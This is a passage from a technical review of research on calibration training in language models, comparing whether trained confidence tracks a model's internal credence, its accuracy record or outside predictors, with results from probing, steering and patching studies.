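GPT-3's median success rate was 21% on the training sub-tasks and 65% on the questions with many right answers, so to score well on those questions it had to state much higher confidence than it had mostly seen in training. Its stated confidence was closer to the right level than the alternatives were, but still too low. However, token probability is a poor measure of confidence on these questions. A model that knows dozens of primes has to divide its probability among them, so each one gets a low probability. On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, token probability had a clearly better Brier score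 than stated confidence, which did no better than the constant baseline.

The result also depended on the training set. When the researchers trained the model on multiplication and division instead, its stated number had a Brier score of 0.363 on the questions with many right answers, close to the 0.374 for token probability.

Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 had not simply learned to write out its token probabilities. To test whether it had learned a simple shortcut, they fitted a logistic regression to the same labels, using the number of digits, the operation and the number format as inputs. They compared this regression with a version of GPT-3 that expressed confidence in five levels. GPT-3 had a better Brier score than the regression on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177, where lower is better), but the two scores were nearly equal on questions with many right answers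 (0.290 against 0.297).

The regression was also a weak baseline. Its training data contained no multiplication or division, so it couldn't learn that these are harder than addition, whereas GPT-3 could have learned this from its pretraining text.

Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning drew on features GPT-3 already had. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as it was after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also trained a linear probe on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each question and answer, from a related GPT-3 model. The probe had a Brier score of 0.140 on multiplication and division. They see this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 was expressing uncertainty it already had. But embeddings that separate right answers from wrong ones may only encode how hard a problem is, and the model could base its reported confidence on that difficulty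 rather than on its credence.

### Accuracy and answer concentration in ten models

A newer experiment measures both candidate signals on every question. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The five datasets were MedMCQA (medicine), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) in four-option and ten-option versions, and program-generated sums in the same two versions.

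The researchers held out whole topics for testing. The medical training questions, for instance, excluded ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. They also chose the topics so that the models' accuracy was similar on the training and test questions.

For each question, they calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Answer concentration, which they call output consistency, is

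$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the option it favors is right and 0.01 if another option is right, but its concentration is 0.88 either way.

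Yax and colleagues attached a linear probe to the end of each network. They trained the probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the network, to predict accuracy from the question and options before the model answered. The targets came from the original model, so training couldn't change the credence the probe had to predict.

Before training, the models' written percentage predictions of their own accuracy had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics. Some of the increase may come from using a probe instead of a written number.

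After Qwen3.5-9B trained on medicine, its confidence on held-out medical topics correlated more strongly with answer concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing. After the same model trained on arithmetic, its confidence on held-out sums correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

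The other models mostly behaved the same way. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with concentration, but on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher.

We would expect the floor at 25% if confidence depended only on how concentrated the model's probability is. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gives the correct one 25%. As it puts more probability on one option, a reasonably competent model becomes more likely to be right, so the best prediction of its accuracy rises. Accuracy falls below 25% only if the model favours a wrong option, and concentration doesn't show when this happens. On the medical topics, then, the trained confidence looked much like a relabelled credence.

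### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic gave a different result because its test questions were so similar to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions involved multiplying by a one-digit number, and the training set included additions of one-digit numbers and multiplications by larger numbers. The training set had no questions that similar to the held-out medical topics.

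To test this, the researchers evaluated every trained model on all five datasets. On arithmetic questions, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic correlated more strongly with accuracy than with concentration, by 0.23. On academic and medical questions, it correlated more strongly with concentration, by 0.14. On every dataset, including arithmetic, the confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions correlated more strongly with concentration, by 0.13 on average. Accuracy on arithmetic is therefore easy to track only after training on similar problems.

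They also measured distance for individual questions. A separate model converted each question into an embedding, and the researchers averaged its distance to the 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the closer the trained confidence came to concentration and the further it moved from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Much of this trend may repeat one contrast from the comparison between datasets, because 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions were arithmetic, and those were near for models trained on arithmetic and far for all the others.

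The models also learned to track the two signals at different times. The correlation with concentration peaked early in training, then stayed stable. On academic and medical questions, confidence at first followed concentration more closely than accuracy on both the training and the test questions. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed concentration on the held-out topics. The models had learned how they did on particular training questions, which didn't help on other topics.

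This order matters for the earlier question of whether reading the credence is easier to learn than a rule based on cues. In this experiment, the models learned to use a signal close to the credence before they learned their own record in detail. The results don't show whether they first went through an even cruder stage, such as predicting the average accuracy for each subject.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model has nearly finished computing its output probabilities, so the probe might have picked up concentration from them. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained all the models with the probe in the middle of the network. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

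| Probe and test questions | Correlation with concentration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of network, medicine | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| End of network, arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Middle of network, medicine | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Middle of network, arithmetic | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Across all models and datasets, the middle probe predicted accuracy less well, with an average correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.73. It still followed concentration on academic and medical questions, which is evidence against the leak. The advantage of accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared, so tracking accuracy seems to need computations from later in the network.

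### First-person and third-person signals

Yax and colleagues describe concentration tracking as first-person metacognition (knowledge about one's own knowledge), because the model uses a property of its own state that is available for any question. They call accuracy tracking third-person, because the model has learned how accurate it is on familiar questions, much as an outside observer could. In this report's terms, the first resembles belief-tracking and the second resembles output matching.

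On this reading, calibration training teaches a model both to use a learned record of its accuracy and to read its own state, but only the second ability transfers to unfamiliar questions. This supports belief-tracking more than we might have expected, since the labels contained only accuracy.

The drawback is that the model can't detect its confident errors on distant topics. If it gives 97% to a wrong drug on one question and to the right drug on another, a report based on concentration is the same for both. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains false statements as well as true ones, so a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal state.

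The report can also become miscalibrated while still tracking the credence, as in the earlier example of minor details about famous people. Correlations don't measure this kind of error, so these results give little reason to expect good calibration on new subjects.

The first-person reading itself warrants caution. A predictor based only on how hard a question looks would also correlate with concentration, because models tend to spread their probability more on hard questions, and it would miss the same confident errors. A correlation of 0.94 within held-out topics is high for such a predictor, and a table of topics couldn't produce it, but the correlation doesn't show that the probe's prediction depends causally on the distribution over answers.

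The third-person reading of the arithmetic result also seems incomplete. All the held-out sums belonged to one category, so a success rate for the category would give them all the same number and couldn't explain a correlation of 0.99. The network must have distinguished individual sums. It may have learned which digits and operations the original model handles badly. It may also have become better at arithmetic than the original model, since the labels indirectly reveal which option is correct. It could then detect the original model's errors by working out the right answer rather than by knowing the model's record.

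In other work, probes transfer less well. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness hold up reasonably well on new datasets within a domain, but not consistently when they move from factual questions to mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports no stable improvement from probes moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. These findings are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues, whose main measure compares two correlations and can favour concentration even when confidence predicts accuracy poorly. Their adapters could also change the network's activations, while an ordinary probe can only read them.

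Models that state their confidence in words have done somewhat better. RLCR's confidences, for example, kept an AUROC of 0.68 on new datasets. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics and has them state a confidence both before and after reasoning. Its ECE was lower than that of the best single-confidence method on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though lower confidence on all questions could also explain this.

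It is uncertain how far Yax and colleagues' result extends to models like these. Their models were small and compressed to 4 bits per weight, and they answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The training was supervised, with accuracy as the target, whereas RLCR rewards a confidence the model writes. The adapters also left the networks unable to answer questions, so the network that produced the confidence could no longer use it when answering. Models that reason first could rely on cues in their own text.

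### Rating one answer and comparing two

If training improved a model's access to a general credence, the improvement should carry over to other ways of expressing that credence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the other, it saw two questions, chose the one it was more confident about, and then answered both.

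To make the training labels, the researchers sampled ten of the model's answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the most common one, which is another measure of answer concentration. The target confidence was the success rate among questions with the same level of agreement, plus a little noise. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to a target of only 35%. This is again relabelling, with answer concentration as the original forecast. When the researchers used the raw agreement as the target instead, AUROC hardly changed, but ECE was 0.27 higher.

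For the comparison task, the label was the question with the higher agreement. Both tasks therefore trained the model to express the same quantity, so a better estimate of it should have helped with both.

The researchers trained on MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and TriviaQA together, then tested on new subjects. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for ratings and, for comparisons, how often the model chose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more.

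| Training | Rating, TruthfulQA | Rating, medicine | Rating, law | Comparing, TruthfulQA | Comparing, medicine | Comparing, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Ratings only | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Comparisons only | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Each kind of training improved performance on its own task for new subjects, but neither helped with the other task. The gains were much smaller than on the training subjects, where AUROC rose by 0.17 on average and ECE fell by 0.57. On TruthfulQA, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 after training on ratings, even though the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

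Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned to rate their confidence and to compare it as separate routines. This is evidence against the simplest form of belief-tracking, in which training teaches a model to base every kind of report on one internal quantity. It is weaker evidence that no such quantity exists. A model could use the same credence in both tasks, but learn from rating only how to express it as a number and from comparing only how to use it to make a choice.

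The tasks also differ in timing. The model rates its confidence after answering, so it can use the answer it has just written, but in a comparison it has to choose before answering either question. Training on ratings may improve how the model judges a finished answer, which would be little help in a comparison.

GPT-4.1-mini did better when trained on both tasks than on either alone, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training led to partly shared representations. For Llama, joint training also improved ratings but slightly reduced performance on comparisons, from 0.69 to 0.66.

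### Facts learned after the original training

New subjects are an imperfect test, because a model may have learned from its original training text which subjects are hard. A stronger test uses facts that nobody could have written about, such as the invented events in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026).

The ESMA method trains a model with two separate prompts for each question. One prompt requests the answer, and the other reads "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and allows only "Yes" or "No". The model earns one point for a correct answer and one point if its "Yes" or "No" matches whether the answer was correct. ESMA makes 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies, without calculating gradients.

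Park and colleagues measure the result with *d*′, a statistic from psychology:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says "Yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the model's "Yes" carries no information about whether its answer is correct. Under the usual assumptions, a greater overall tendency to say "Yes" doesn't change *d*′.

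Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters output "Yes" for about 58% of the TriviaQA questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, for a *d*′ of 0.20. After ESMA, it still output "Yes" for 58% of the questions it got right, but for only 23% of those it got wrong, and *d*′ rose to 0.93.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model with an established calibration method. ECE fell from 0.80 to 0.08, but *d*′ rose only to 0.43 and AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.70. The calibration method therefore mostly changed the overall level of confidence.

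The improvement from ESMA carried over to other sets of trivia questions. On FreebaseQA, for example, *d*′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12. In contrast to Steyvers and colleagues' results, the improvement also carried over to a different format. In a single prompt that was not used in training, the model could either answer or reply "I don't know". Its choice matched its knowledge on 65% of questions after ESMA, compared with 52% before.

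For the test on new facts, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the original 1.5-billion-parameter model on half the questions and answers in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events. This raised its accuracy on the dataset from 1% to 52%. They then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA questions. On the invented facts, *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while accuracy stayed at 51%. A table of topics learned from TriviaQA or the original training text would not have helped with invented facts, so Park and colleagues conclude that ESMA linked the model's self-reports to the facts it had just learned.

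Judging by the published figures, this result rests on very few answers. The model got 51.09% of the questions right, so if its self-reports had all been "No", 48.91% of them would have been correct. The actual figure was 48.97%. If these figures and the *d*′ of 0.65 describe the same answers, the model reported "Yes" for only about one question in a thousand. The AUROC of its underlying probabilities for "Yes" and "No" would be a better test, but Park and colleagues give it only for other questions.

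The design also makes it hard to tell whether the model's confidence followed its credence in an answer or only its recognition of the question. The model had trained on half of the questions, and its accuracy of about 50% suggests that these were mostly the ones it could answer. It could therefore have picked out the questions it could answer almost as well by recognizing them from training as by reading its credence. Recognizing a question, like recognizing a name, is a fact about the model's state, but it isn't a degree of belief in an answer.

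Park and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning methods on the invented facts, but the models forgot the facts almost entirely before their self-reports improved, so there was nothing to measure.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, used a different design that compares two versions of a model on the same question. The versions came from the open models Olmo 3 and Marin, whose developers had saved them during the original training. The researchers built a "knowledge contrast set" of questions that one version gets right and another gets wrong. As with Fu and colleagues' labels from several versions, a rule based only on the question can't succeed.

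They trained confidence estimators on early model versions and tested them on later ones. They also tested a measure that needs no training, the total probability a model gives to different wordings of its preferred answer. As a benchmark, they trained estimators on correctness labels from the later versions, using separate questions.

For Marin 8B on Jeopardy! questions, the preferred answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, almost equal to the benchmark's 0.890. On the contrast set, it reached only 0.760, while the benchmark reached 0.825. The estimators trained on early versions also fell short of the benchmark on contrast sets.

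These results count somewhat against the suggestion that a model's own answer distribution is the best guide it has to its errors. If it were, an estimator trained on labels couldn't have done so much better on the contrast set. Part of the gap may arise because later versions are usually the ones that are right. On TriviaQA, a rule that used only the order of the Marin versions had an AUROC of 0.783 on the contrast set. But Wang and colleagues also report a measure that gives equal weight to facts the model learned and facts it forgot, and the estimator trained on labels does better on that measure too.

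Training one estimator on several versions of a model at once improved the results on contrast sets, as expected from Fu and colleagues' similar remedy. Wang and colleagues also found that estimators that performed equally well on one version could behave very differently on others. They argue that a vast number of confidence functions fit any single version, and that only some depend on what the model knows.

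## Whether a model predicts its own correctness better than an outsider can

Researchers can compare a model with other models as well as with its own later versions. If trained confidence depends on an internal state, the model that has this state should have an advantage over an outsider that sees only its questions and answers. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model's stated confidence depends on its credence.
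2. The credence contains information about the model's success that an outsider cannot work out from the question and answer.
3. Training teaches the model to use that information.
4. The outsider is equally capable and learns from the same records of right and wrong answers.

Together, the premises imply that the model should predict its own successes better than the outsider does. Information that only the model can use this way is called privileged access. If the model does no better than the outsider, at least one premise is false, though not necessarily the first.

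The second premise is the least secure. A network computes its credence from the question, and another network that learned from similar text may compute nearly the same credence. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. The spread of a single model's sampled answers had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with this difficulty, and 0.44 among problems the model got right. A wide spread means low answer concentration, one of the proxies for credence. A report that followed the credence perfectly would therefore also follow difficulty that all the models share, and an outsider could predict much of the report.

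If a model and an outsider predict the model's correctness equally well, the model may have no access to its credence, or its credence may contain little information specific to the model. Better predictions by the model are also ambiguous, because they could come from the model resembling itself more closely than any outsider does, rather than from access to its credence.

### Predicting behaviour

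Models have shown the clearest advantage over outsiders in predicting their own behaviour, rather than their own correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses to a prompt, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The method worked only on simple tasks and failed when the prediction required reasoning about a long output, such as a story.

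Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that such an advantage could come from differences between the two models. They asked 21 open models, without further training, to judge the grammar of nearly identical sentences, and compared these judgements with the probabilities the models gave the sentences. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its judgements should match them better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such difference. A model's judgements matched another model's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, and matched its own no better than this similarity would explain.

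Llama 3 and GPT-4o are very different models, so part of the 17-point gap may reflect that dissimilarity. But the two experiments also differ in whether the models were trained to predict themselves, and privileged access might appear only after such training.

### Two models trained on each other's records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can. They collected answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and labelled each answer right or wrong. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 records to predict either its own correctness or the other model's. The prediction was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. In a second version, the predictor saw only the question and the name of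 the model that would answer it.

| Predictor → model predicted | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen → Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama → Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The accuracies in the question-only version are weak evidence for this. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so always predicting a correct answer would be about as accurate.

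The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, so privileged access would make its lead larger on its own answers. When the predictors could see the answer, the pattern was the opposite, with Qwen leading by 0.054 on its own answers and 0.087 on Llama's. When they saw only the question, Qwen led by 0.031 on its own answers and 0.006 on Llama's. This difference is consistent with privileged access, but it is small and, with about 3,500 test questions, could be due to chance.

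An outsider that sees the answer also has an advantage, because it can judge the answer using its own knowledge of the subject. If Llama picks a wrong option because it believes a falsehood, it will probably judge that option correct, while Qwen may know the option is wrong. In a comparison of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, and its lowest score was on its own answers. A model could have full access to its credence and still predict its own correctness less accurately than an outsider that knows the subject better.

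Training on other models' records also helped. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including its own. The second training set was about eight times as large, which may explain part of the gain. In another test, predictors saw the question and the chosen option. Leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered their AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what these predictors learned therefore applied to models in general, like the third-person signal that Yax and colleagues describe.

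### Self-assessment against consensus

If models share a sense of difficulty, their average judgement may predict a model's success better than its own judgement does. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 released models and six benchmarks. Before attempting a question, each model answered yes or no to whether it could answer it correctly. The consensus was the average of these judgements across models. For a typical model on each benchmark (two models on one benchmark), Moran and Whiting also repeated the request 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's self-assessment. The table gives the AUROC for predicting that model's correctness.

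| Benchmark | Model | Self-assessment | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

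The consensus did better in six of the seven comparisons and about equally well in the other. But averaging many judgements cancels out individual errors, so the consensus could do better even if every model had information about itself that the others lacked.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing models in pairs. If each model's confidence reflects its own abilities, a model that predicts it can answer a question should be more likely to succeed than one that predicts it can't. The rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was only 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. It disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

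The exception was the MATH benchmark, where the correlation was 0.072 and did not depend on differences in accuracy. This was because models trained to reason often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because they want to measure whether a model can assess its abilities without using them.

However, models usually state their confidence in an answer after working through the problem, as in RLCR. The models in this experiment made their judgements before they had an answer to be confident in. Those judgements were also yes-or-no, which hides differences between, say, 60% and 90% confidence. The results are good evidence that these models had little individual foresight, but weaker evidence about how they would judge a finished answer.

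### How agreement hides private knowledge

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes any private knowledge a model has about its own correctness hard to detect. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 10. If B can tell perfectly which of its own answers are right, and predicts that A is right on those same questions, its predictions about A are correct on 80 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79. If A correctly identifies 80% of its own successes and 80% of its own failures, its AUROC is 0.80. The two scores are nearly equal, although B's predictions use no information specific to A.

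The difference between A and B shows on the 20 questions that only one model answers correctly. If A's errors in predicting its own correctness are spread evenly, its AUROC on those questions is still 0.80, while B's prediction is wrong every time.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied this idea to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma's had an advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness.

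The researchers then tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A probe trained on these questions alone could learn to predict the other model's correctness and invert it. On these questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. With a larger Qwen model added as a possible outsider, the gains in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant.

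These gains are smaller than the paper's summary might suggest, because its figure of about 5% is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, which is close to chance, and that several of the outside probes were slightly below chance.

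Selecting only disputed questions can push an outside probe below chance. In the example, B's knowledge of its own success is useful on the full set but misleading on the 20 disputed questions. A gap on such questions could therefore arise even if only B's activations held private information. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the gap reflects private knowledge because outside probes get much worse on disputed questions while a model's own probes keep an advantage. This suggests that some of the models hold private information, but the size of the gap overstates how much a given model knows about itself.

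On mathematics, however, outside probes did better. They led by 0.004 to 0.011 on competition problems and by 0.09 or more at the best layer on school mathematics, though each school mathematics comparison had only 142 to 216 disputed questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent, while recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. The model's own advantage on factual questions was near zero in early layers and grew with depth from about the tenth layer, which fits this explanation.

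Timing may also contribute, because the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered. Factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, but a mathematics solution could run to 2,048 tokens, and the model would not yet have made any mistakes in its working. A model might gain private information about its solution only while writing it.

Even on factual questions, much of the signal came from familiarity. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the full factual sets.

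### What a model's own record adds

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem from outside the model. Its method, XConf, keeps a record of the model's past tasks, each with the confidence the model stated and whether it succeeded. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. This step is relabelling, with a separate correction for each kind of task. XConf also shows the model some of these cases, asks for a revised confidence and averages it with the success rate. None of this changes the model's weights.

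Zhang and colleagues tested whether XConf did more than detect hard questions. For each of four models, they scored a question's difficulty by how many of the other three had solved it, then compared right and wrong answers only between questions with the same score. The table gives the average AUROC over nine benchmarks.

| Source of confidence | All questions | Difficulty held constant |
|---|---|---|
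| Stated confidence | 0.765 | 0.736 |
| Success rate in similar past cases | 0.834 | 0.778 |
| XConf | 0.844 | 0.788 |

XConf still led stated confidence by 0.05 with difficulty held constant. Replacing a model's own record with another model's lowered the AUROC of the past-cases estimate by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. The substitution failed on the sixth, a set of hard reasoning tasks on which the models' errors agreed least. Models therefore have individual patterns of failure, so the ties in other experiments can't simply be due to a lack of such patterns.

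But XConf's lead is not evidence of privileged access, because the past-cases estimate is an outside predictor that uses the model's stated confidence and its graded record. This estimate does better than stated confidence alone, which shows that the stated confidence left out something predictable about the model's failures.

Stated confidence gives more support to the idea of access. Its AUROC fell only from 0.765 to 0.736 when difficulty was held constant, so most of its ability to separate right from wrong answers did not come from the difficulty measured here. This contrasts with Moran and Whiting's results, perhaps because these models judged finished solutions. However, difficulty was measured on only four levels, and questions at the same level can still differ. Holding the question's difficulty constant also does not rule out that an outsider might notice the same errors by reading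 the same solution.

### What privileged access would establish

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even if a model beat every comparable outsider, this would not establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a system to represent its own states as its own. Every computation in a language model uses internal states. A model uses them to classify the sentiment of a review, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Similarly, a system could follow a simple rule to output "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became unusually large. Its reports could be accurate and depend on information no outsider had, without the system representing anything about itself.

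Singh and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. They found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the initial representations of the input words, before the network had processed them in context. Because the text was enough to predict the labels, success on this task does not show that the models had access to their internal states.

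Belief-tracking requires less than introspection in this strong sense, since the model need not represent the credence as its own. Privileged access would not establish belief-tracking, because the private information might be something other than the credence, such as how familiar a name is to the model. Belief-tracking also doesn't require an advantage over outsiders. If two models have nearly the same credences, the second can predict the first's correctness as well as the first can, even when the first reports its credences faithfully.

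### Which results concern trained confidence

Most of these experiments tested models that the researchers had not trained to report confidence.

| Experiment | Training by the researchers | What the predictor predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, main comparison | Models fine-tuned on correctness labels | Correctness |
| Moran and Whiting | None | Correctness |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Separate probes only | Correctness |
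| Zhang and colleagues | None for the models | Correctness |
| Binder and colleagues | Models fine-tuned on records of behaviour | Behaviour |
| Song and colleagues | None | Sentence probabilities |

Only Xiao and colleagues' main comparison bears directly on what correctness labels teach a model. Its result counts against the idea that such training gives a model a large advantage in judging itself. However, the fine-tuned models judged answers that their original versions had given. They also gave their confidence in response to a separate prompt, whereas RLCR models report it as part of producing the answer.

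The nearest comparison for RLCR comes from Damani and colleagues. On new datasets, their outside classifiers separated right from wrong answers less well than the RLCR model's stated confidence did. We would expect this if the model had privileged access to its own correctness, but the classifiers judged a different model's answers, which may have been harder to judge.

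## What calibration training changes inside the network

Comparisons with outside predictors measure how much a model's confidence predicts, but they can't identify the internal state that produces it. Researchers can look for that state by reading a network's activations, or by changing them and checking whether the stated confidence changes. Most of this work is on models without calibration training, so it describes what the training starts from. A few studies compare a model before and after training.

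### Probing, patching and steering

In the earlier example, the model answered "Michio Sugeno" and added "80%". The network processes text in layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from the activations of earlier tokens. When the model writes "80", the activations can therefore contain information from the question, the reasoning and the name.

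Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the 80% depends on the activations at the line break just after the name. She can begin by training a probe. She records the activations *h* at that position for thousands of questions, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* predicts whether the answer was right. If the predictions are also accurate on new questions, *h* contains information about correctness.

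In steering, a researcher takes the average activations for answers with high stated confidence, subtracts the average for answers with low stated confidence, and adds a multiple of the difference to *h*, the activations at one position, while the model runs. In patching, she replaces *h* with the activations from another run, such as one that ended in "40%". If steering raises the stated confidence from 80% to 95%, or patching lowers it towards 40%, the stated confidence depends on something at that position.

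Even if a probe predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does, the model may not have privately doubted its answers. A probe fitted to correctness labels approaches the same target as calibration training, the success rate given the information available, which can differ from the model's credence. On the earlier questions about misconceptions, a good probe would use the wording to output 0.3, although the model's credence was 0.9.

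The network may also not use the information a probe finds. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict both correctness and stated confidence from positions in the text where steering did not affect stated confidence. Steering and patching directly test whether the network uses the information, but they can push activations into states that never occur naturally. The output may then change only because the intervention disrupted the network. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this and found that their changes stayed within the normal variation between questions.

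### How models produce a number before calibration training

Their main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and questions from TriviaQA. After the model answered a question, the researchers gave it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose a confidence category without any reasoning. The ratings were informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or compute it along with the answer and retrieve it later. The results favour retrieval. Steering changed the ratings at the line break after the answer, mainly in layers 21 to 25, and at the last token before the rating, mainly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the line break. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so the activations at the line break can't depend on it. The network must already have computed something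 there that affects the rating.

In a patching test, the researchers replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered confident ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer recovered part of the confidence. Replacing the line-break activations on a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence question lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating on the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not shift the ratings in a consistent direction, so the activations at the line break carry information about confidence and not only about the content of one answer.

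Finally, they cut attention connections in 12 neighbouring layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Connection cut | Ratings that changed | Most affected layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the rating to the question and answer | About 10% | None |
| From the rating to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

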